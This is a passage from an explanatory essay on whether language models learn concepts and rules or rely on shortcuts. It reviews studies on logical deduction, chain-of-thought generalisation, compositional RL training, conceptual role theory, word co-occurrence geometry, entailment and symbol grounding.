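C follows if the set contains A→C, or if it contains both A→B and B→C. For instance, there are 20 possible sets of three rules. Ten of them contain A→C, and three of the other ten contain both A→B and B→C, so C follows in 13 of the 20.

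Now take a system that answers "yes" whenever there are three or more rules and "no" otherwise:

| Rules in the set | Sets in which C follows | Sets in which counting is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 6/15 | 9/15 |
| 3 | 13/20 | 13/20 |
| 4 | 13/15 | 13/15 |
| 5 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| 6 | 1/1 | 1/1 |

Counting is right 82.5% of the time, averaged equally over the six set sizes. It involves no deduction and doesn't even require reading which letters the rules connect.

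An examiner could make counting useless by including equal numbers of "yes" and "no" problems at each size. The examiner would have to drop sizes five and six, because C always follows at those sizes. On the other four sizes, counting would score exactly 50%. But a different shortcut, answering "yes" whenever some rule has C as its conclusion, would still score about 82% on these problems. That shortcut fails on cases like B→C alone, where nothing leads from A to B.

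Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty on a larger scale. To balance the "yes" and "no" answers for every number of rules up to 80, they had to generate 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they kept. A BERT model trained on the balanced set got 68.1% of the six-step answer-first problems right, up from 57.3%. The model trained on the unbalanced set dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on six-step problems when they tested it on balanced ones. Together, these results are good evidence that BERT had been relying on the number of rules.

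A score of 68.1% is still poor, and plenty of other features remained in the data. More facts make a "yes" more likely. Longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call the branching factor:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

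Features like these become more informative in combination. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes". This rises to 97.5% if the branching factor is also between 2.65 and 2.75, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. To balance this last group without shrinking it, half of its problems would need the answer "no". Only 0.9% do now, so Zhang and colleagues would have to generate about 0.5/0.009, or 56, times as many problems. Some other combinations are even more lopsided, and nobody could list every feature a network might find, so they think it infeasible to remove all such features from the data.

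### Writing out the steps

BERT had to output its answer at once, whereas a reasoning model writes intermediate steps first. Writing the steps might help a model follow the rule, but it might also give the model one more thing to imitate. To find out, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

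The task uses strings of letters and two operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The two operations form four possible ordered pairs. When the test used pairs from the training data, the models produced the full chain correctly 100% of the time. When they had trained on three of the pairs and were tested on the fourth, they did so 0.01% of the time. When the training data covered fewer pairs, they never did.

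On the fourth pair, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues think the models copied the most similar pattern from training, so they finished "F1 twice" as if it were "F1, then F2". A simple shortcut would produce the same error. The letters can be changed and moved in either order with the same result, so "F1, then F2" and "F2, then F1" always have the same answer. In a training set without "F1 twice", every problem that mentions F1 therefore has an answer with the letters both changed and moved. A model that learned this regularity would fit the training data perfectly and fail on the missing pair.

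That coincidence cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, reversing the string, so that the order of operations affected the answer. On unseen pairs made from reversal and F2, the models still got the full chain right at most 9% of the time. Models trained only on "F1, then F2" were also tested on "F2, then F1", and they got every answer right even though every step they wrote was wrong.

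Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters. One model returned four letters when given five.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem as the foundation of their account. In outline, it is

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + sampling error

R_train and R_test are the average penalties in training and testing, B is the largest possible penalty for one example, and Δ is the difference between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem sets only an upper limit on R_test, and that limit rises with Δ. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which no average penalty could exceed anyway. A model that had learned both operations perfectly would satisfy the inequality, and so would one that had learned nothing general. The failures are consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't predict them, so the argument depends on the experiments.

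### How far small models can carry the argument

The first version of the study used a model with about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that such a model is far too small to reveal anything about reasoning in models thousands of times larger. The revised version partly answers this objection. Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and saw the same pattern at every size. They also further trained two existing language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on the letter task. On the missing pair, Llama got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%.

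Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, but the narrow training might. Llama and Qwen went through about 3 million training examples of a single exercise, in which F1 and F2 were arbitrary symbols defined by the exercise itself. The results show that narrow training can produce a narrow skill even in a model with broad pretraining, but they are much weaker evidence that such a model can't combine things it learned during pretraining. Zhao and colleagues caution that their task lacks the richness of natural language, and that outsiders can't measure how much a test differs from a commercial model's training data.

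The models quickly picked up a missing combination after a tiny amount of extra training in which about 0.015% of the data was of the unseen kind. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems without giving the model a general ability. However, a model that needs so little extra training has probably already stored the two operations in a fairly reusable form. It may only have lacked evidence that they can occur in every combination.

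According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the researchers also cited a case in which Google's commercial model Gemini correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. The Decoder's reporter put the question to two stronger models, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both got it right. The example shows that a model can write a correct step and then ignore it, but it is weak evidence of how often current models do so.

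### Kambhampati's approximate retrieval

Large commercial models may work in a similar way, if they perform the "approximate retrieval" that Kambhampati suspects. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) contrasts this process with a database lookup, which returns a stored record exactly. A language model instead rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources. It may therefore fail to reproduce a text it trained on, and may also produce one that nobody has written before. Kambhampati attributes both the models' creativity and their made-up facts to this process.

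He also calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, as the pencil-and-paper model of sentences about the moon did with two or three words at a time. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model. This is a fair description of the model's inputs and outputs, but it is misleading about the mechanism, since a language model doesn't look up counts in a table.

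Kambhampati's evidence came from planning problems, such as finding the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these, and its accuracy fell sharply when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that makes no difference to ordinary planning software. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest models are much stronger. His analysis of why models can seem better at planning than they are is less dated. A model may supply general knowledge about weddings, for example, and a reader may take it for a wedding plan without checking whether the steps interfere with each other. Or a person who knows the answer may keep asking the model to try again until it gets the answer right. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, since the person is the one selecting the right answer. He proposes letting the model suggest plans and having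 a separate program check them.

He grants that retrieval and reasoning are hard to tell apart in people too. When an interviewer first asked why manhole covers are round, the candidate had to think. Later candidates had often read the answer in advance and could give it just as well.

By 2026 Kambhampati had extended the hypothesis to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. The words make a useful continuation more likely, whether or not they describe steps the model carries out. He cites experiments in which models did well with irrelevant or meaningless traces. On this account, models have improved fastest at mathematics and code because computers can check the results. Training can then reward any imitation of written steps that leads to a correct result, so the model never has to learn the general procedure.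 He thinks that each model can follow only a limited number of steps, and that newer models have raised this limit, though unevenly.

It isn't obvious what could refute this hypothesis. Kambhampati already argued in a 2024 paper that when a model succeeds after further training on planning problems, the training has turned planning into retrieval. If "approximate retrieval" covers every way of recombining what a model has read, it includes writing an original proof, and also storing the procedure of forward chaining and applying it to new facts. The hypothesis then no longer competes with the claim that the model has learned the rule.

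This view competes with the view that models learn the rule if it predicts different errors. A model that retrieves answers should do worse as problems become less similar to its training text, even when the same procedure would solve them, whereas similarity should matter little to a model that applies the procedure. The small models that Zhao and colleagues studied clearly did worse as similarity fell. The question is harder to settle for the leading commercial models because their developers keep the training data secret. OpenAI's Bubeck disputes one well-known piece of evidence, the failure of reasoning models from 2025 on a set of puzzles once the puzzles got complex enough. He attributes the failure to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. All the researchers the magazine interviewed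 accepted that failures on certain reasoning tasks, especially those of small open models, may not carry over to the newest systems.

### Marcus's contrast between statistics and understanding

In *Statistics versus Understanding*, an essay from early 2024, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that generative AI uses statistics as a substitute for understanding. In one of his examples, from 2020, he and Ernest Davis gave the language model GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, but Marcus presumes that words like "thirsty" and "absentmindedly" made a death statistically plausible.

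His later examples come mostly from image generators. Users who asked for someone drawing with the left hand tended to get someone drawing with the right. Requests for a particular time on a watch tended to produce 10:10, the time most watch advertisements show. These errors are more informative than ordinary mistakes because they all lean towards whatever is most common, whereas a system that just drew hands badly would not favour the right one.

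Marcus acknowledges that the generators sometimes did put the pen in the left hand, and that some users found elaborate prompts that worked. He takes this as proof that the systems could draw the scene but had failed to understand the request. One would also expect the same results if a system could register "left" but the far more common right-handed picture usually overrode it. Similarly, many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two", although they know it was Noah. The familiar story overrides a name they understand. Such errors show that frequency strongly influences the output, but they leave open whether anything else does too.

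The contrast in Marcus's title is also less sharp than it looks, because every language model outputs probabilities, however it arrives at them. If a network carried out forward chaining on a SimpleLogic problem and then gave "yes" a probability of 0.99, its method would still be deduction even though its output was statistical. The two sides disagree about which regularities a model has learned, and counting rules is a much clearer example of a bad regularity than "statistics" in general.

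### People use shortcuts too

Goedecke's main complaint about the study is that Zhao and colleagues hold models to a standard no person meets. People also rely on familiar templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and give up on hard problems, and experts often reason badly outside their own field. Goedecke thinks that anyone who calls a model's reasoning fake should either test people on the same task or define real reasoning.

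This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few shortcuts that a model has no concepts at all, because the same inference would apply to people. It is less effective against the claim that a particular model lacks a particular rule. People who fall for the Moses question can usually see the mistake when someone points it out, and then answer from what they know. In the letter task, someone who could apply F1 and F2 in three of the four pairs would almost certainly manage the fourth, though this is a guess because Zhao and colleagues tested no people.

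Goedecke also objects that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. Real reasoning models often write "wait" and change direction, but the training text in the letter task contained no corrections to learn from. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can recover from a mistake. But applying a known operation twice is part of most reasoning, so a model that can't do it has a problem even if the task itself is only computation.

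### Whether a shortcut survives broader training

A shortcut persists in training only as long as it helps the network answer correctly. In the example with six rules, counting scores 82.5% on the original problems and 50% once the answers are balanced, so training on balanced problems would push a network towards a different method. Training on many kinds of problems might have the same effect without anyone planning it, because a shortcut that works for one kind will often fail on another. Sceptics can answer that broader data also contain more shortcuts, and that a large network can learn many of them.

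Several groups have tested this view by training language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then checking whether the models can combine skills in new ways. The mathematics study *OMEGA* (2025) supports the view. After training on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but they failed in almost all cases when a problem required two skills together.

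Training on combinations has given better results. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. For a model with 30 billion, the figures were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved games with more numbers than they had seen in training, using arrangements of operations that the training had not included. They remained weak at expressions with deep nesting on the right, such as 9 − (8 − (7 − 2)).

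Models may first need some exposure to combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to those with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen worked two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, even though it had the individual skills. The paper notes that another group found otherwise, so the requirement may depend on the task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills was not always enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

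These results don't fit the simplest version of either view. Practising two-part problems made models much better at three-part ones, which should not happen if they only retrieved templates of a fixed length. But the models also needed examples showing that one skill can follow another, which should not be necessary if they had fully learned both skills as general procedures.

SimpleLogic has proved more learnable than the BERT results suggested. In 2024, *Reasoning in Transformers* added full proofs to the data so that models could train on the derivation as well as the answer. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, then combined several changes. They altered problems slightly to create near-identical pairs with opposite answers, which cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02, though they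 did not try to remove every misleading feature. They also trained the same network both to answer directly and to write out the steps of forward chaining.

Vompa and Tammet trained on rule-first problems and tested on answer-first ones, as Zhang and colleagues had. Practice at writing the steps raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points on average within the training range. The matched pairs added about 7 points when the network also had that practice, and nothing measurable when it didn't. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing left to learn from once the shortcuts are removed. As they increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers became about as reliable as answers with written steps on problems needing no more than the six steps used in training.

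Labels in the input helped their networks by marking which words were facts, conditions and conclusions, and the task was still artificial. Writing out the steps still worked better than answering directly for deductions longer than those in training. But changes to the training and the network greatly improved transfer from one source of problems to the other, where BERT had clearly failed, even though the data still contained some of the misleading features.

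## The view that learning word patterns well can yield the concepts

Supporters of this view accept that language models learn word patterns, and argue that a system that learned them well enough would gain the concepts, or a good part of them. One argument is that if a concept consists largely in its relations to other concepts, and people's writing displays those relations, then text contains much of what a learner needs. A separate argument is that if working out what produced a text is the best way to predict it, then training a model to predict text should push it to work out the facts and thoughts behind the words.

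Someone could accept only one of these. They might agree that text displays the relations but expect models to learn shortcuts instead, as BERT did when it relied on the number of rules. Another person might agree that predicting text well requires tracking what people think about strawberries, but deny that this amounts to having the concept.

### Concepts defined by their connections

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller's octopus argument rests on an unproven assumption that words get their meaning from what they refer to. People understand "justice", although nobody can point to it, and "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing could exist. They can reason that a King of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, even though the city has no king. They also understand that a treaty is more than the paper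 it is written on, because it remains in force after somebody burns the paper.

Even for ordinary objects, reference seems to explain less than one might expect. Postage stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of pheromones if intelligent ants ran the post office. People can judge such cases without having considered them all before, because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the post office will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them, because the change in the concept of payment carried over to the concept of a stamp.

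Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. It holds that a concept is defined by its connections to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from Ned Block, the philosopher who imagined the conversing lookup machine. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people who use it can say very little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about force still have meaning.

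On this account, a model has part of the concept of a stamp if it assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters to have them delivered. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what one looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who lived before chemistry and had a concept of water without knowing that water is H₂O. On their view, having a concept is a matter of degree, and reference is an optional part.

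For the argument to work, the right relations must be present in the text, and the model's internal states must relate to each other in the corresponding way. For instance, a symbol means "and" only if combining it with "true" and "false" gives "false". Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell which concepts a model has from its design, training data or objective alone. This is equally a problem for sceptics who argue from the training objective and for anyone who argues that a model must have a concept because the relations were in its training text.

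Knowing how things relate may also not be enough to tell a learner what those things are. If a text described colours only by their similarity, with orange between red and yellow and so on around the colour wheel, a learner could get the whole wheel right but rotated, with "red" where people have green. Real text makes this mistake less likely because it also links colours to things like blood and grass. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which text-only models recovered the main geometry of colour space, and others in which a few worked examples were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. These results suggest that the models already had most of the structure, and that a little contact with the world helps.

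The theory must also specify which connections count, because if all of them do, two people who disagree about the price of stamps have different concepts of a stamp. The relations in text seem more useful for inferring than for sorting or acting, the other two abilities in the working standard. They help with sorting only when somebody describes the object in words.

### Predicting text by recovering its causes

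The argument from prediction starts from the fact that people's concepts helped produce the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to astronomy, where someone who records the moon's path can work back to a theory of gravity because gravity shapes that path. They also cite mathematical work showing that, in a system with several changing quantities, a record of one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. It is therefore hard to judge by intuition what a learner could work out from text.

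Their other example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion. AlphaFold never received a zinc ion as input, but it often correctly arranged the parts of the protein around the place where the ion belongs. Predicting the shapes well apparently required some information about chemistry that was not explicit in the data.

Arithmetic shows why variety matters. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and a large network could store all the answers. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to add two ten-digit numbers, so a network that gets these right in general must have some procedure. The argument from prediction extends this to everything people write about. It holds only if text carries enough traces of its causes, the text is too varied for simpler methods to predict equally well, and training finds the better method.

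Even if all three hold, the causes of text include people's mistakes. A perfect predictor would predict what people write about the moon, including the false parts, much as the best predictor in Arbital's story learned when User2 would press the button. It would need a good model of the moon to do this, because facts about the moon account for many of the sentences. But its training would reward it for matching the sentences, whether or not they are true.

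### From "trained on strings" to "represents only strings"

Some linguists rule out this kind of recovery from the start. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer them in a reply to critics for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They describe a common line of reasoning that they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a system of rules that builds sentences from nested structures.
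2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings, meaning sequences of words.
3. Noam Chomsky established in 1957 that statistics about strings cannot account for such a system.
4. Therefore language models have not learned language in this sense.

Chomsky's example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical although its words hardly ever occur together. A model that counts short sequences, like the pencil-and-paper one, can't tell an unusual sentence from an ungrammatical one. Futrell and Mahowald accept that today's models are also statistical and train on strings, but deny that these models share this limit. Children learn to talk from sounds, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Probabilities don't exclude structure either, since linguists have long worked with grammars that build nested phrases and assign each sentence a probability.

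This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can answer the question from the training data alone. It doesn't establish that any particular model has learned the structure, and Futrell and Mahowald say only experiments can show that. They think experiments already show nested grammatical structure in language models, though they concede the models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. Most of their evidence also concerns grammar, which a system could master while still having a poor concept of, for example, a postage stamp.

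Two of the experiments they cite show that networks trained on the same sentences can learn different rules, depending on how they are trained. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a learner can move the first "is" to the front or move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give "Is the man happy?" They differ on "The man who is tall is happy", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" McCoy and others reported in 2018 that their networks had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and others used the same training data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

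### Different models with the same score

Statisticians call a property of a model identifiable if enough data would determine it. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that much of what people care about in language models is not identifiable from prediction error. They trained networks on an artificial language in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Two rules define the language: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never follows a b.

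No string in this language begins "abaa", because that breaks the second rule. A network given this beginning could still follow the first rule by adding "bb", which makes three of each letter. It could also add anything else without affecting its score, since neither the training data nor the test contains such a string. The networks followed the first rule on 43.7% of beginnings like this, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained more networks with added examples, either helpful or misleading, of how to continue these impossible beginnings. These networks all reached the same minimal error on the ordinary test, but they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers of each letter equal.

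There is no correct way to continue "abaa", so a network that ignores the equal-numbers rule there has not made a mistake. The experiment shows that the score does not determine how a network will continue such strings, not that networks tend to continue them badly. Trained networks followed the rule 43.7% of the time, compared with 0% for untrained networks, even though training did not reward them for doing so. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which are tendencies of a network's design and training method to favour some solutions over others.

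In ordinary language, few beginnings of a text are impossible, but many are so rare that they hardly affect a model's average penalty. If one kind of problem accounts for one in a billion predictions, and a model's penalty on it is 10 higher than necessary, the average rises by only 0.00000001. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind about learning a task from examples in the prompt. In the setting they study, for any model that has this ability, there is another that lacks it but predicts almost exactly as well overall.

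The argument from prediction therefore depends on both what would predict well and what networks tend to learn. Varied training text may discourage shortcuts, but it doesn't guarantee a general solution. Likewise, sceptics can't conclude that a model must be using shortcuts just because shortcuts would have been enough to get its score.

### A family tree made from counts

Some conceptual structure is easy to get from text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies one example, the "is a" relation, as in "a bird is an animal" and "an animal is an organism". The paper takes these relations from WordNet, a database that links nouns to broader categories. In one small part of WordNet, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

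They then measured how often pairs of words occur near each other, compared with how often they would if words were scattered at random:

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the words separately. M is 0 if two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often. On average, M falls steadily as the number of steps between two words in the tree increases. Nava and Wyart fitted this curve to it, where d is the number of steps:

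f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

"Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, by way of "plant". "Flower" and "bird" are four steps apart, by way of "plant", "organism" and "animal". Putting these distances into the formula gives a small table of similarities:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
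| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

These numbers come from small differences in how often words occur together. On the fitted curve, "flower" and "tree" occur together about 18% more often than they would by chance, and "flower" and "bird" about 1% more often.

The family tree can now come out of the table by arithmetic. Give plants the value +1 and animals −1, then multiply each number in the "flower" row by the value for its column and add up the results: 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105. The "tree" row gives the same total, and the two animal rows give −2.105. The table has returned the original pattern, multiplied by 2.105. Mathematicians call a pattern with this property an eigenvector and its multiplier an eigenvalue. The table has four basic ones:

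| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.161 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.105 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.801 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.801 |

Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives every word a single fixed vector, in effect builds its vectors from the patterns with the largest multipliers. If each vector had only two numbers, word2vec would separate plants from animals but not flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart prove that in any regular tree of this kind, the broad divisions come before the finer ones within them, provided that similarity is positive and falls with distance.

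Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words each. The main directions in word2vec's vectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. The same was true of the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score possible next tokens. The researchers left out words with several meanings, and their theory covers word2vec's training but not Gemma's.

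The result supports one premise of the argument from conceptual role, because the word counts separated plants from animals even though nobody had labelled the words. The result also weakens a popular kind of evidence for concepts in language models. Kiho Park and others had found that the vector for a narrower category is roughly the vector for the broader one plus another vector at right angles to it. They explained that this arrangement is useful because it lets a model switch from "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same pattern from vectors built from the fitted curve alone. They conclude that the geometry need not reflect any special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

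The concepts in a language model could still be more than co-occurrence. One would expect this geometry both in a model that reasons with these categories and in one that only stores which words go together. But if word2vec has it too, finding it in Gemma is poor evidence that Gemma reasons with the categories. The table of similarities is also symmetrical, while the relation it came from is not, since all birds are animals but not all animals are birds. In the full tree, one of the main patterns varies with how general a word is, which could show which category includes the other. A model would still have to use that information to infer that something true of all animals is true of birds.

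### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, one can work out from the probabilities of sentences which ones entail which. William Merrill had earlier helped prove a less optimistic result, that even perfect answers about which expressions are equal can leave a language's meaning undetermined.

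The simplest version assumes that speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe to be true. Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and that only three sentences exist: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A speaker who knows that John has two can truthfully say either of the last two sentences, and picks each half the time. The probability of hearing "two cats" followed by "a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, the same as the probability of hearing "two cats" twice. These are equal because "two cats" entails "a cat". "A cat" does not entail "two cats", so the probabilities differ when "a cat" comes first. "A cat" followed by "two cats" has a probability of 1/12, but "a cat" twice has a probability of 5/12, because a speaker who knows that John has one cat can only say "a cat" again.

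Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes that they try to tell the listener something new and to keep it short, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. The chance that a speaker who has said x will go on to say y rises with the information y adds and falls with the effort of saying it. Writing $ for the end of the text, the theorem is that x entails y exactly when

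p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The ratio on the left compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y adds no information, so only the effort of saying it affects the ratio. The ratio on the right compares saying y again after y with stopping after y. The repetition also adds no information, so the two ratios are equal. For example, "I have a cat" adds nothing after "I have two cats", but "One is orange" does. According to a later correction to the theorem, the ratios can also be equal when the two sentences almost contradict each other.

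The theorem applies to a model with perfect probabilities. Estimating them by counting would take roughly 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, about the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that it would do so accurately enough. The formula depends on the probability that people say the same thing twice in a row. They rarely do, so a model could estimate this probability badly and still have a low average error. In an artificial language with seven sentences and speakers who behaved exactly as assumed, even simple counting models separated entailed from unentailed pairs better than chance.

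*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test detected entailment clearly better than chance, but in the wrong direction. In theory, a speaker should be less likely to add a sentence that follows from the previous one, but on all the general collections of sentence pairs, the models gave entailed sentences higher scores than the others. Models that predicted text better generally did better on this reversed test, and one model improved at it throughout training.

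The assumption about speakers was probably the problem. Merrill and colleagues searched several kinds of writing for sentences that followed from the five before them. Such sentences made up 0.24% of those in Wikipedia and 1.88% of those in a collection of news articles. Under the theory, they should have made up at most about one in 22,000, by a cautious estimate. People repeat themselves for emphasis, as when a restaurant reviewer complained of a lemon in his beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." They also draw conclusions and sum up. Merrill and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes the conclusion after it easier to take in, which makes writers more willing to state it. They acknowledge that this doesn't yet predict when the test should reverse. With "and" and "or", for example, the test worked in the original direction. Hardly anybody says "I saw James" and then adds "I saw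 James or Olivia".

The reversal also makes the result weaker evidence of meaning. A sentence that follows from another usually shares its topic and many of its words, so a model that tracked only relevance would also tend to give it a high score. Merrill and colleagues checked that sentence length did not explain the result, but relevance still could. Their tests with passive sentences are better evidence. After "Olivia saw Mia", the entailed sentence is "Mia was seen" and the wrong one is "Olivia was seen", so each repeats one of the names. The reversed test worked here too, although the right answer in these examples always named the person mentioned last. The probabilities therefore carry information related to entailment, but it is unclear how much of it is about entailment itself.

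### Linking words to scenes during training

Entailment connects sentences only with other sentences, but Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked how a connection between words and their surroundings formed during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene, such as a note that a child takes a book from his mother. They gave each word one token for its use in notes and another for its use in speech. Before training, a model treats the two tokens for "book" as no more related than "book" and "giraffe".

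Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch to predict the next token, then tested them on new passages. In the matching condition, a note records that the child asked for a new book, the child then says, "I love this", and the model has to predict the spoken word "book". In the mismatched condition, the note mentions a toy instead, but the word to predict is still "book". They tested 100 nouns this way, in ten passages each, using the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

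The measure is surprisal, which is the same as the training penalty. If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.02 after the matching note and 0.005 after the mismatched one, its surprisals are 3.91 and 5.30. The difference, 1.39, is the information the model gained from the matching scene. Wu and colleagues call the average of this difference over all passages and mismatches the grounding information gain. It grew steadily in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It stayed small in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything read so far into a running summary.

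The models might have learned only which scene tokens and spoken tokens often occur in the same stretch of text. To check, Wu and colleagues counted how often each pair occurred together and calculated R², the share of the variation in gain across words that these counts explain. In the transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept growing. They conclude that the models first relied on co-occurrence and later on something richer.

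A learning threshold could explain part of the fall in R². Suppose a model needs to see two words together about 50 times to learn the link between them. Early in training, the common pairs have passed that number and the rare ones haven't, so the counts explain the differences in link strength well. Once nearly all the pairs have passed it, the counts explain very little, even though the model learned every link from words occurring together. The falling R² therefore shows that the strength of a link doesn't just reflect how often the pair occurred, but the model may still have learned the link from co-occurrence alone.

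Wu and colleagues looked inside the network and found attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that link the scene word to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off late in training raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. The model was therefore using the object in the current scene to predict the spoken word, which is more useful than a general expectation that children talk about books.

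In the text-only version, both the scene and the speech consist of symbols, and Wu and colleagues accept that one could describe the result as binding one symbol to another. In Harnad's example, the learner has matched the entries of two dictionaries. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them, using an image network that had never trained on text. For the mismatched condition, they used an image generator to replace the object in the photograph. The gain was smaller but followed the same course, with R² again peaking early and then declining. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still ask what makes the network's encoding of a photograph represent a book. But the experiment supports the argument from prediction on a small scale. The training objective did not include linking words to scenes, and the models learned to do it because it helped them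 predict the next word.

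## The view that one model uses both rules and shortcuts

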